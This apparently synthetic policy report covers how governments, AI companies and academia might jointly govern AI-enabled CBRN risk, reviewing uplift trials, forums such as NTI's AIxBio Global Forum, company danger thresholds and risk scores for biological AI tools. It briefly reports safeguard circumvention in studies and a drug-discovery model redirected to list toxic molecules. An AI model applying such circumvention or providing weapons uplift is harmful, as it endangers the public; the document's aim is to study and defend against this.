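# Joint governance of AI-enabled chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk by governments, companies and academia

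## What AI adds to CBRN risk, and who controls what

CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and covers weapons, the materials that go into them and the risks they pose. For decades governments have used treaties, export controls, licences and intelligence work to try to stop such weapons from spreading. Artificial intelligence complicates this effort because it can supply expertise, which is harder to inspect or intercept than a shipment of uranium.

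Joint governance of AI-enabled CBRN risk means that governments, AI companies and academic institutions agree on rules and share the work of carrying them out. The argument for it is that each group has different resources. Governments have threat intelligence and the power to make law, companies have the most capable models and the records of how people use them, and universities produce much of the data and many of the specialised tools.

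### The AI systems in question

General-purpose models, such as the large language models (LLMs) behind ChatGPT and Claude, handle many kinds of task, from drafting a letter to explaining a laboratory protocol. Biological AI tools are narrower: they learn from biological data and predict or design molecules, genomes or their properties. Evo 2, for instance, was trained on about nine trillion base pairs of DNA, and researchers have used it and its predecessor to design working viruses that infect bacteria. Nobody has published a complete AI design of a new human pathogen with laboratory proof that it works, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026). Nearly all of this technology is dual-use, meaning useful both for legitimate work and for causing harm. A tool that predicts how a virus escapes immunity, for example,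 helps vaccine designers but might also help an attacker.

How a developer releases a model determines who can intervene afterwards. Anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can run and alter it without oversight. When people use a model through an application programming interface (API), it runs on the host's servers, so the host keeps the weights and can watch for misuse, refuse requests or close accounts. The large AI companies mostly offer their strongest models this way. Biological AI tools are often more open. Chan and colleagues cite a count of 1,107 of these tools in 76 countries. The analysis behind that count looked closely at 57 leading tools and found that 82.5% had at least one open-source component. Of the tools it rated potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source. It found no correlation between how useful a tool would be for misuse and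 how hard it was to get.

Most of the argument about AI and CBRN weapons concerns uplift, which is how much better a person does at a task with AI than with other available resources. A chatbot that recites a textbook therefore gives no uplift to someone who already has the textbook and can find the relevant passage.

### Why biology dominates the debate

The four kinds of weapon have different bottlenecks. A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Producing either takes large industrial plants, and states guard both. Even an AI model that explained the physics perfectly would not give its user the material. Radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, depend on sources that hospitals and industry keep under licence, so the main defences are locks, inventories and regulators.

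Chemical weapons fall somewhere in between. Their ingredients, called precursors, often have ordinary industrial uses, and governments track the most worrying ones under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The finished agent is dangerous to make and handle. AI can clearly contribute something. Researchers once redirected a drug-discovery model towards toxicity, and within hours it had listed tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules. But making a weapon from such a list would still be difficult, mostly because of the chemicals and equipment required.

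Biological agents reproduce, so an attacker does not need a large stock of rare material. Scientists publish genetic sequences openly, and companies make DNA to order. Knowledge, data and laboratory skill remain scarce, but AI might plausibly supply the knowledge and partly make up for a lack of data and skill. Arguments over who may use which model, and who may train on which dataset, are therefore mostly about biology. The main physical checkpoint is DNA synthesis, where, as Chan and colleagues put it, a digital sequence becomes a physical molecule.

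This reasoning explains the emphasis on biology but doesn't show that the other risks are small. In *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, Hersman and Nelson (2026) complain that the field focuses too much on a lone terrorist with a pandemic virus. They point out that chemical weapons and explosives involve different technical steps, so a virology test is weak evidence of whether a model could help someone make them. Some companies, they add, publish pandemic tests without reporting whether the same models could aid a chemical attack. They also warn that AI could help people get round export controls, which would matter most for weapons whose materials are the main obstacle. Their article is an opinion piece and gives no measurements, but their objection to using one kind of test for every weapon seems right.

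### What the uplift studies found

Successful biological attacks are very rare. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* gives one explanation, which is that few people want to commit one and those who do seldom have the expertise. If AI gave expertise to anyone who asked, that accidental protection would weaken, which is why researchers have concentrated on novices.

Early tests found little sign that LLMs added to the risk. OpenAI tested 100 people and found that GPT-4 gave at most a mild, statistically insignificant gain over internet access. The research organisation RAND found no significant difference between attack plans that teams wrote with and without an LLM. The models then improved, and in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that measures AI capabilities.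 It was still unknown whether a beginner could turn such answers into laboratory work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial between June and August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use only the internet. The other could also use the then-current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on five tasks that together simulate making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in.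 Staff trained them only in laboratory safety.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, against five of the 76 with internet only (6.6%).

That is a weak null result. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. So few participants finished that, by the researchers' later calculation, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* notes that one or two lucky participants could change the figure substantially, and that the data support "no large effect" better than "no effect".

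But the finer measurements favored the AI group. In cell culture, which means keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 procedural steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model chosen after the fact and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range is compatible with AI slightly reducing the success rate, having no effect, or more than doubling it.

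A second study from the same month gives a very different impression. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices computer-based biology problems from eight sets of tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants without a science background alternated between working with and without LLMs, while the other 47, who had science and programming backgrounds, worked in only one condition. Accuracy rose from about 5% without LLMs to over 17% with them, a little more than threefold. The headline figure, "4.16 times more accurate", is an odds ratio (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) rather than a ratio of the two percentages. On three of the four task sets that had expert scores, novices with LLMs beat the experts, who had 15 to 30 minutes a question and no AI.

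Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty in getting past the models' safeguards. This is weaker evidence than a test of the safeguards would be, because it only shows that most participants didn't complain. The researchers also found that the models working alone often outscored the novices using them, so the novices limited performance even on computer-based tasks.

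### Why the two studies differ

Both groups of researchers used roughly the same generation of models, so the gap cannot be due to better AI. The obvious explanation is tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire by practice and find hard to write down. Laboratory work needs far more of it than computer tasks do.

Scientists at SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, think this explanation is given too much weight. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) say that routine manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without, while learning to diagnose unfamiliar failures takes years. The trial partly supports them, since more than half of the internet-only group managed cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be hard. But about 93% of that group did not complete the core sequence, so the sequence as a whole was evidently hard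 even if some parts were easy.

In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reanalysed the trial's transcripts and notebooks. In the original coding, 56 participants in the AI group had requested the right materials for one task but only 12 of them had succeeded at it, which seemed to show a lack of practical skill. The reanalysis checked what people had used in their last attempt and found that only 29 had both the right materials and the right method. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, compared with 21% of the original 56, although those 29 may also have been the more able participants. The models had often given wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. The trial therefore partly measured the errors of mid-2025 chatbots, and a repeat could find more uplift.

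### What is still unknown about late-2026 models

Neither the laboratory trial nor the computer study shows how much the models of late 2026 would help. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, and their participants had no specialised biological software built around the models. Zhang and colleagues did not test physical work.

Newer evidence comes mostly from tests of models without people. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gives results from the Virology Capabilities Test, SecureBio's set of troubleshooting questions. Experts averaged 22% and novices using mid-2025 models averaged 28%, while newer models alone scored 55% to 61%. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many benchmark tasks no longer distinguish between models, and that recent gains are concentrated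 in the hard tasks that theory links to real-world risk. Hindustan Times reported that Anthropic said in August its Claude Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. But when *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested AI agents on choosing the next experiment from real laboratory records, the two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met only about 41% of the grading criteria. LabBench is a company's own test, with 20 tasks and one run each.

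More benchmarks are on the way, including the 100 tasks on reading raw laboratory data in OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*. But a model's score doesn't show what a beginner would do with its answers. Only a trial with people can show that, and trials are slow. Hong and colleagues held their last session in August 2025 and published in February 2026, and they note that newer biology-specific models had appeared by then. No comparable trial with 2026 models appears to have been published. Without such evidence, companies have tightened their safeguards under their own risk thresholds because they could not rule out that their models would seriously help novices, which is a lower bar than demonstrating that they would.

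Novices are only part of the problem. Chan and colleagues expect lone actors to gain information but still lack practical skill, while organised groups can pool their skills and turn the same information into capacity. States already have more capability, so their relative gain may be small, but even a small gain could have large consequences. An insider at a laboratory may already have the access that a model's safeguards are meant to protect. No published trial has measured uplift for any of these actors.

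### Who holds what

The table lists what each party could contribute to a shared framework and what it would need from others. The entries for governments and companies largely follow Hersman and Nelson.

| Party | Holds | Lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Classified threat intelligence; power to legislate, inspect and prosecute; diplomatic channels | A full understanding of what current models can do; companies' data on suspicious users |
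| AI companies | Model weights; usage records; the ability to restrict or close accounts | Classified intelligence on states and terrorist groups; authority over competitors |
| Universities | Biological data; many of the biological AI tools; specialist scientists | Threat intelligence; any view of what people do with a tool after downloading it |
| Think tanks and research non-profits | Independent tests, trials and policy analysis | Power to enforce anything; guaranteed access to models and usage records |
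| Funders and journals | Conditions on grants; decisions about what to publish | Influence over privately funded work and over results that authors post themselves |
| DNA manufacturers | Order records; customers' identities; the ability to refuse an order | Knowledge of what a customer intends or has asked an AI model |

Each party may lack information that another holds. A company may notice a user asking odd questions, as companies have reported, but have no means of learning that the same person is already under investigation. An intelligence agency may know about the person but never see the questions. DNA manufacturers come last in the chain and can act on what they see through synthesis screening, which checks what customers order and who they are. Hindustan Times reports that the heads of several AI companies have signed an open letter asking the US government to require such screening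 by law. They were in effect asking for a safeguard in another industry because their own safeguards cannot cover models that other people release. The US government has since moved at least partway towards this. Homeland Security Newswire lists a report in *Science* on new US rules for ordering synthetic DNA.

Even producing the evidence on uplift required several of these parties. A non-profit ran the laboratory trial on three companies' models, and its funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

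### Where "whole community" comes from

The phrase "whole community" comes from American emergency management. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) adopted a "whole community" approach to disasters in 2011, under its administrator Craig Fugate, and that year's national preparedness goal used the same words. In a large flood or hurricane, government cannot reach everyone, and neighbours, churches, shops and charities do much of the rescuing and feeding whether or not a plan mentions them. FEMA therefore wanted to include them in planning from the start and have officials build on what already worked locally.

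In a whole-of-community framework for CBRN risk from AI, governments, companies, universities, think tanks and funders jointly make and run the rules. As in preparing for a flood, people outside government already control much of what matters. But while a town can safely tell everyone where the sandbags are, some of what these parties know would help an attacker, and some of it is a state or trade secret. They therefore cannot share everything with everyone, and any such framework has to settle early who learns what.

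## Bringing the parties together and dividing the work

Somebody has to decide who learns what, and no existing organisation has authority over governments, AI companies and universities all together. People who want a joint body therefore have to create one or adapt an existing organisation. They need to settle who hosts it, who sits on it, who funds it, what it may decide and what it publishes. The choice of host matters most at the start because it affects who will agree to take part.

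### Choosing a host

A ministry or government agency is well suited to host work that involves secrets or legal force, because its staff can hold security clearances and its minister can turn advice into regulation. But the work then follows the government's priorities. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), for example, is part of NIST, the country's standards agency. CAISI belongs to an international network of similar institutes, and NIST says CAISI's participation should help to "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". A Chinese laboratory is unlikely to see that host as neutral. Britain's AI Security Institute lists the network's ten members, which include Kenya, Singapore and the European Union but not China.

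An international organisation has a better claim to neutrality, but it is slow. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on global security, compared seven existing bodies before it set up a forum. NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum Structure and Goals* (2024) uses the International Civil Aviation Organization, which has 193 member countries, as the model for a United Nations host. The organization's council guarantees influence to the states that matter most to air transport, and an AI body could do the same for the states that build the models. But the organization takes about two years to produce a standard, which NTI thought was probably too slow for AI. NTI also doubted that countries would agree to create a new UN body for AI.

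The case for an international host is stronger for chemical and nuclear weapons than for biological ones. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and the International Atomic Energy Agency already have inspectors, and either could add AI-enabled risks to its work. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, so biology has no obvious host.

Independent non-profits can start quickly and invite whomever they like. NTI chose this route because it wanted a host that both companies and governments would trust. Its models were the World Economic Forum and IBBIS, a foundation that develops biosecurity tools with industry. But non-profits cannot compel anyone, and they have to find donors. NTI also warned that IBBIS might have limited reach without official ties to the UN or similar bodies.

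The remaining option is an industry association. Its members understand the models and can change their own practices without waiting for a law. But they also have a commercial interest in every rule they write, so outsiders have little reason to trust them when they say a rule is strict enough.

### The AIxBio Global Forum

NTI first convened its forum on AIxBio, the overlap of AI and biology, in 2024. According to NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum* page, the forum has more than 25 members. Those who chose to be listed include people from Google DeepMind, the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience, Tianjin University, the Indian Institute of Science and a Nigerian genomics centre. Their institutions span an unusually wide range of countries, but Google DeepMind is the only large AI company on the page, and no ministry is listed.

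The Forum produces advice. Two working groups met in autumn 2024, and Teran, writing for NTI, reports that more than 50 experts took part. One recommendation was to agree on how biological design tools should record information about their use, so that DNA manufacturers could learn more about why a customer wants a sequence. Tool developers, many of them in universities, would have to record the information, somebody would have to set a common format, and the manufacturers would have to use it. The Forum can bring them together but cannot require any of them to act.

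Since then the Forum has issued regular scans of new capabilities and a public statement, supported by more than 35 experts, calling for safeguards. In August 2026 it added a working group on how evaluators test AI models for dangerous biological abilities, with participants from China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, convenes the group with NTI.

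The rules of this group show how much a host may have to give up to bring such people together. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) rules out certifying models, auditing companies' safety frameworks and making release decisions. Participants may discuss only information already lawfully public. NTI does not publish the membership list, and nobody may attribute remarks to a person or organisation. The group plans to produce a research agenda, a classification of evaluations, a reporting template and an exercise in which participants apply the same finding to a release decision and see why their answers differ.

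These limits probably make Chinese and American participation possible, since nobody needs permission to share secret information. They also prevent the group from reviewing unpublished company tests, which may be the most informative ones. Anonymity seems acceptable for a group that writes voluntary guidance, but it would be much harder to defend if the group decided which scientists could use a model.

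In 2024, NTI planned for the Forum to become an independent entity with its own staff within two or three years. NTI was still convening it in August 2026. Under the plan, the Forum can take money from philanthropies or governments, and its leadership should protect it from undue influence by any one funder.

### The RAND and Helena workshop

A workshop costs less than a standing body and can examine in more detail who should do what. RAND and Helena, an organisation that backs projects on global problems, held one in Washington on 14 and 15 January 2026 and published the proceedings in May. According to *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, 2026), 22 participants worked in small teams on different links in the chain of risk, such as model capabilities, weak points in supply chains and gaps in governance.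 They identified what each proposed measure would depend on, how it could fail and what trade-offs it would involve. They produced a set of measures with preliminary roadmaps and specified which stakeholders would be responsible.

Naming who should carry out each action is rarer than it should be. RAND and NTI held a workshop with about 25 experts in Paris in February 2025, alongside an international AI summit. Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues (2025), in *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures*, say that the participants came from advanced industrial economies. They proposed eight actions, including forming "coalitions of the willing" and finding contact points at the World Health Organization and UN institutes. RAND's project page of the same title lists the actions but does not name anyone to carry them out. It adds only that they need sustained funding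 and public-private partnerships.

Assigning a measure to a stakeholder does not mean the stakeholder will accept it. The Washington participants were AI researchers, biotechnology and industry leaders, biosecurity experts, ethicists and "systems thinkers". RAND's description does not mention government officials, although many measures of this kind would need a ministry or regulator to act. The two-day workshop had no power over anyone, so its output is best read as a draft for others to negotiate.

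### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum has a permanent staff and members who control the models, both of which the workshop lacked. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and it announced in May 2024 that Amazon and Meta were joining. It is a non-profit in the legal category that American trade associations use. According to its *Our mission*, representatives of the member companies make up its board, and member fees fund the Forum. It says it does not lobby. Unlike the other three bodies described here, it covers chemical, radiological and nuclear threats as well as biological ones.

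Under the rules on the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, a company must show that it can build or deploy frontier models, publish guidelines for assessing and reducing their risks, and have a review process that could delay or suspend a release. Members also commit to three years of financial support. The forum defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms everything that has been in wide use for at least a year. That definition leaves out the developers of most biological AI tools, however dangerous the tool. The forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) lists six members, all American. Their representatives include Anthropic's head of global affairs and Google DeepMind's head of frontier policy and public affairs.

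The organisation has produced technical reports on safety frameworks and given grants for research on AI and biology, and its members have agreed to exchange information about threats. It has not claimed any power to stop a member from releasing a model. Its main formal power is over admission, and a company that dislikes the conditions can choose not to join.

Some of its members want a stronger body. According to press reports in September 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* relays a report that it would also set the qualifications for independent auditors, and that the companies disagree over whether it should test models itself. They had wanted federal oversight, but the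 White House told them to find an industry consensus first. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has compared the idea to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates American stockbrokers. However, American law requires most brokers to join that authority, and a government commission supervises it, whereas the new body would start without compulsory membership or government supervision. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards, as ETV Bharat reports in *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

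### The UK AI Biosecurity Lab

The British government announced the AI Biosecurity Lab on 24 October 2026 and describes it as the first organisation in the world dedicated to AI biosecurity. Of the headline figure of "up to £300mn", £100 million is government funding, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). The rest, up to £200 million, is in-kind support from two companies. OpenAI will give £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will give up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support.

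Credits pay only for use of the donor's own product, so a biologist's salary or a sequencing machine has to be paid for with the public money or later donations. The donor also sets the list price, and may spend much less than the credits' face value to serve the model. The pledges still have value, because a laboratory that uses AI heavily could run up very large bills. But the lab has £100 million to spend as it chooses, so describing it as a £300 million institution would be misleading.

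Google DeepMind will join research projects but has committed only to "look to provide" access to its models. Basecamp Research, a British company, will contribute its biological models. The lab's public partners will be the UK Health Security Agency, the Animal and Plant Health Agency and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. The lab will be an independent non-profit with a scientific advisory committee drawn from universities, industry and the third sector. Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, notes that the government has not named a director, site or start date, or said how many years the £100 million must last.

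On paper, this is the most complete of the four partnerships, with substantial funding and with ministries, companies and academics all involved. But its first tasks are to detect new biological threats early and to speed up work on vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures. The government has not asked the lab to decide who may use a dangerous model or dataset, and the lab will itself be one of the users with privileged access. It therefore adds to the country's defences but does not meet the need for a joint rule-making body.

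### Can a body judge the companies it depends on?

If the lab's scientists discovered that an Anthropic model gave serious help with a biological weapon, they would have to report this about the supplier of up to a third of their announced backing. They might soften the report even without a threat from Anthropic, because a team that has built its software around one model knows it could lose months of work if access ended.

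The reply is that defenders need these models. If AI helps attackers, the people who design vaccines and watch for outbreaks should not have to work with weaker tools, and only a few companies make the strongest ones. This is a good reason for defenders to use the companies' models, but not for them to be the judges as well.

Britain has mostly kept these jobs apart. Its AI Security Institute evaluates frontier models and received £120 million in extra public funding in the same announcement. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) describes how Britain tends to create separate institutions outside government departments for different parts of AI policy. As long as that separation holds, the objection to the lab is minor. It would become serious if ministers began asking the lab whether a particular model was safe to release or how strict the access rules should be. The separation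 is already less clear for medicines designed by AI, because the lab will help to inform their regulation and some of its suppliers may have a commercial interest in those rules.

The AI Security Institute also has to depend on companies to some extent, because it needs access to their models to test them. But governments could pay for that access or require it by law, so that evaluators do not have to rely on companies' gifts. Having several suppliers also helps, because the lab could switch to another company's model if one withdrew. The terms on withdrawing credits and on companies reviewing results before publication matter a good deal, but the government has not announced them. Reid also mentions that Matt Clifford, who leads Anthropic's international affairs, used to be the Prime Minister's AI adviser. Such moves are common and are not evidence of wrongdoing, but they are another reason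 to publish the terms in full.

Companies have the most visible conflicts of interest, but other parties have them too. University scientists may oppose limits on data they need for their papers. Defence ministries want strong tools for their own laboratories. Non-profits that test models often need the companies' permission, and they may compete for grants from the same few philanthropies. A joint body that excluded everyone with an interest would have no expertise left. Instead, it can ask members to declare their interests and to leave the room when a decision affects their employer, and it can ensure that no party has the final word on its own products.

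### Signs that a joint body is failing

A lack of decision rights is easy to see, but it may not always be a problem. NTI's evaluation group has none by design, and a group that compares testing methods may not need any. It becomes a problem when governments or companies cite such a group as proof that somebody is managing the risk. A fair test after a year or two is whether anyone can name a model release, grant condition or regulation that changed because of the group's work.

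A missing party matters most when it controls something the others cannot replace. Six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security", a pledge that covers independent testing and early warnings. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta have not signed. A framework for biological risk could have a similar gap if it included every large AI company but left out DNA manufacturers or the academics who build biological AI tools.

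Dependence on one funder is harder to detect from outside, because a body may have many sponsors and still rely on one of them. A useful test is whether it could keep its staff and finish its work if its largest contributor left. Contributions in kind should count too, because a body might pay its own salaries and still be unable to function without one company's model.

Some recommendations leave nobody responsible for carrying them out. Alongside the Forum's public statement, NTI's *International Experts Urge Collective Action to Address Emerging AIxBio Risks* says that "governments and private funders" should invest in safeguards for biological AI tools. Almost everyone could agree with that, and no particular official has failed if it doesn't happen. The advice that life science funders consider biosafety and biosecurity when they award grants is better, because a funder can do this alone.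 A recommendation becomes a task when it names the organisation responsible, the deadline and the budget that will pay for the work, and when that organisation has agreed to do it.

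## Agreeing which AI capabilities are dangerous

Before anyone can restrict dangerous models, the parties have to agree which models are dangerous. Suppose one company offers detailed help with virology only to vetted laboratories, while a competitor with an equally capable model offers it to everyone. People whom the first company turns away can use the competitor's model, so the restriction annoys legitimate scientists and does little to improve safety. The companies may not realise that they disagree, because each can truthfully say that its model falls below its own danger threshold.

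### From a harm to a safeguard

Building a shared measure takes five steps. The parties name the harm they want to prevent and list the capabilities of concern, which are those likely to contribute to mass harm if someone misuses them. They then test models for those capabilities, set a threshold, and choose a safeguard for models that reach it.

Each step involves choices that can change the answer, as a study by researchers at Amazon and Nemesys Insights shows. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) defined the harm as a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack that causes at least 100 casualties. They divided the attack into stages, from acquiring materials to using the weapon, and asked people with little relevant education to write plans. For biology, participants had to have taken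 at least one college course in the subject but not finished a degree in it. One group had only ordinary internet search and another had the AI model. A third group planned without the model and then revised their plans with it, so the researchers could measure how much the model helped people improve a plan separately from how much it helped them write one. Experts scored the plans without knowing which group had written them.

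The findings depended heavily on which threshold the researchers used. By one measure, the model gave expert-quality instructions across the domains. But they confirmed "material uplift", meaning a statistically significant improvement that is large enough to matter, only for radiological weapons. A company that restricted any model able to give expert-quality instructions would have had grounds to act in several domains, while one that waited for material uplift would have acted in only one. Neither result shows that anyone could carry out a plan, since nobody had to obtain radioactive material.

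### The thresholds at three companies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework that links thresholds to safeguards. Anthropic repeats its definitions in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. OpenAI's definitions are in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's are in version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, published later that year.

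| Company | Lower threshold | Upper threshold | Weapons covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1: the model significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make or obtain, and then use, known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | CB-2: the model can stand in for the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a novel weapon | Chemical, biological |
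| OpenAI | High: the model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021 | Critical: the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or can complete the whole engineering cycle for a regulated or novel biological threat without human help | Chemical, biological |
| Google DeepMind | CBRN uplift level 1: the model helps people with low to medium resources enough to add to the expected harm at a severe scale | None | All four |

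The lower thresholds look similar, but OpenAI's has an explicit baseline, the tools available in 2021, and the choice of baseline matters more each year. If evaluators compare a new model with everything the public can already use, including last year's free models, each release may add only a little risk. Over many releases, the total risk could then increase greatly without any single model crossing the threshold. A 2021 baseline avoids this problem, but it may also lead a company to restrict a model that offers nothing an attacker couldn't download elsewhere.

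The companies also differ in which risks they cover. OpenAI lists nuclear and radiological risks as a subject for research but sets no threshold for them. Anthropic's two labels cover only chemical and biological weapons. Radiological uplift of the kind Gupta and colleagues found would not by itself put a model over either company's threshold, although the companies' other policies might still restrict the model.

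Anthropic says it is difficult to be fully confident whether a model has CB-1 capabilities, and it has "conservatively treated" recent models as if they do. It therefore applies protections to these models, including classifiers that monitor conversations in real time, controls on who can be exempted from the classifiers, rewards for people who find ways around them, and security against theft of the model weights.

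But the label does not fully determine the safeguards. Anthropic treats Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities and gives it the same chemical and biological protections as Claude Opus 5. Claude Opus 5.5 also counts as CB-1 but has the expanded biological safeguards that Anthropic built for Claude Fable 5. So two companies could agree on a label and still offer very different access.

### How one model could get different labels

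Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats CB-1 as reached and CB-2 as not reached. The company based this partly on a comparison with Mythos 5.1, which it had released three weeks earlier. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in the tests and did not improve on several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below CB-2.

Those weaknesses included a lack of original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch. Anthropic had asked outside specialists to rate Mythos 5.1's help on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median score was 2, which means help that saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists judged the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it a 0. No expert has yet given any Anthropic model a 4.

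Another exercise, run by Frontier Design Group, produced contrary evidence. It paired biologists with specialists in using AI and gave the teams 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Two teams had plant disease specialists and three had general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored only slightly higher, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. Frontier Design Group concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise in this scenario, which is uncomfortably close to what CB-2 describes. But five teams working on one defensive problem are weak evidence about weapons. Anthropic acknowledges some uncertainty in its judgement.

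Under OpenAI's definitions, Opus 5.5 would probably rate High, because High and CB-1 both concern people with basic training and known weapons. It is harder to predict whether it would rate Critical, because CB-2 covers models that can replace an expert a team lacks, whereas Critical covers models that enable an expert to develop something new. A model that made experts much more productive but couldn't replace them would fall short of CB-2, yet an assessor might reasonably rate it Critical. Anthropic's published evidence doesn't show that Opus 5.5 is that capable, but the two definitions could easily give different results for a somewhat stronger model. A system that made a known regulated biological agent with no human help would also be Critical but not CB-2.

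Google DeepMind's threshold depends on expected harm, so an assessor who thought most novices would still fail in the laboratory might place Opus 5.5 below it, even while agreeing that the model gives excellent advice. The framework also has no upper CBRN threshold, so it cannot capture Anthropic's distinction between CB-1 and CB-2.

Even one company's definition can change. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold used to concern help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' policies. Anthropic replaced this with a test of whether a model can substitute for world-leading specialists, and called the change a clarification. In June 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not reach CB-2, but wrote in the system card, *Claude Fable 5*, that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced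 threat actors". Under the earlier wording, that statement would have made it much harder to argue that the model was below the threshold. The new wording is more precise, and Anthropic restricted the model's biological capabilities anyway, but an outsider who compared only the labels would not know that the definition had changed or that this affected how the model could be classified.

Vague wording is common across the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. The scores cover what companies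 wrote rather than what they did, and some are out of date because Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026. OpenAI is rewriting its own, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Laws in the European Union and California now refer to these documents, so courts may eventually have to decide what a word like "severe" means.

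### Scoring biological AI tools

Company frameworks leave out most biological AI tools. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and RAND Europe tried to fill the gap with the Global Risk Index. Chan and colleagues cite its findings on 57 leading tools.

According to *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, by Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues, the Index assesses each tool's misuse-relevant capability, maturity and availability. Assessors combine these into an overall colour, on the reasoning that a worrying ability matters more if the tool already works well and anyone can get it. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* lists 13 of the 57 tools as Red, meaning high concern, and another 15 as Amber, meaning they need case-by-case review. The percentage that Chan and colleagues give implies that eight of the 13 Red tools were fully open-source.

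Tools that predict which mutations help a virus escape immunity illustrate the scoring. RAND mentions this function in several of the Red tools. The capability score would be high for a tool that covers viruses with pandemic potential. Maturity would depend on how well the predictions match laboratory results, and availability on whether people can download the tool or must ask its developers for it. A well-tested, downloadable tool would probably be Red, while an unreleased early prototype with the same function might score lower.

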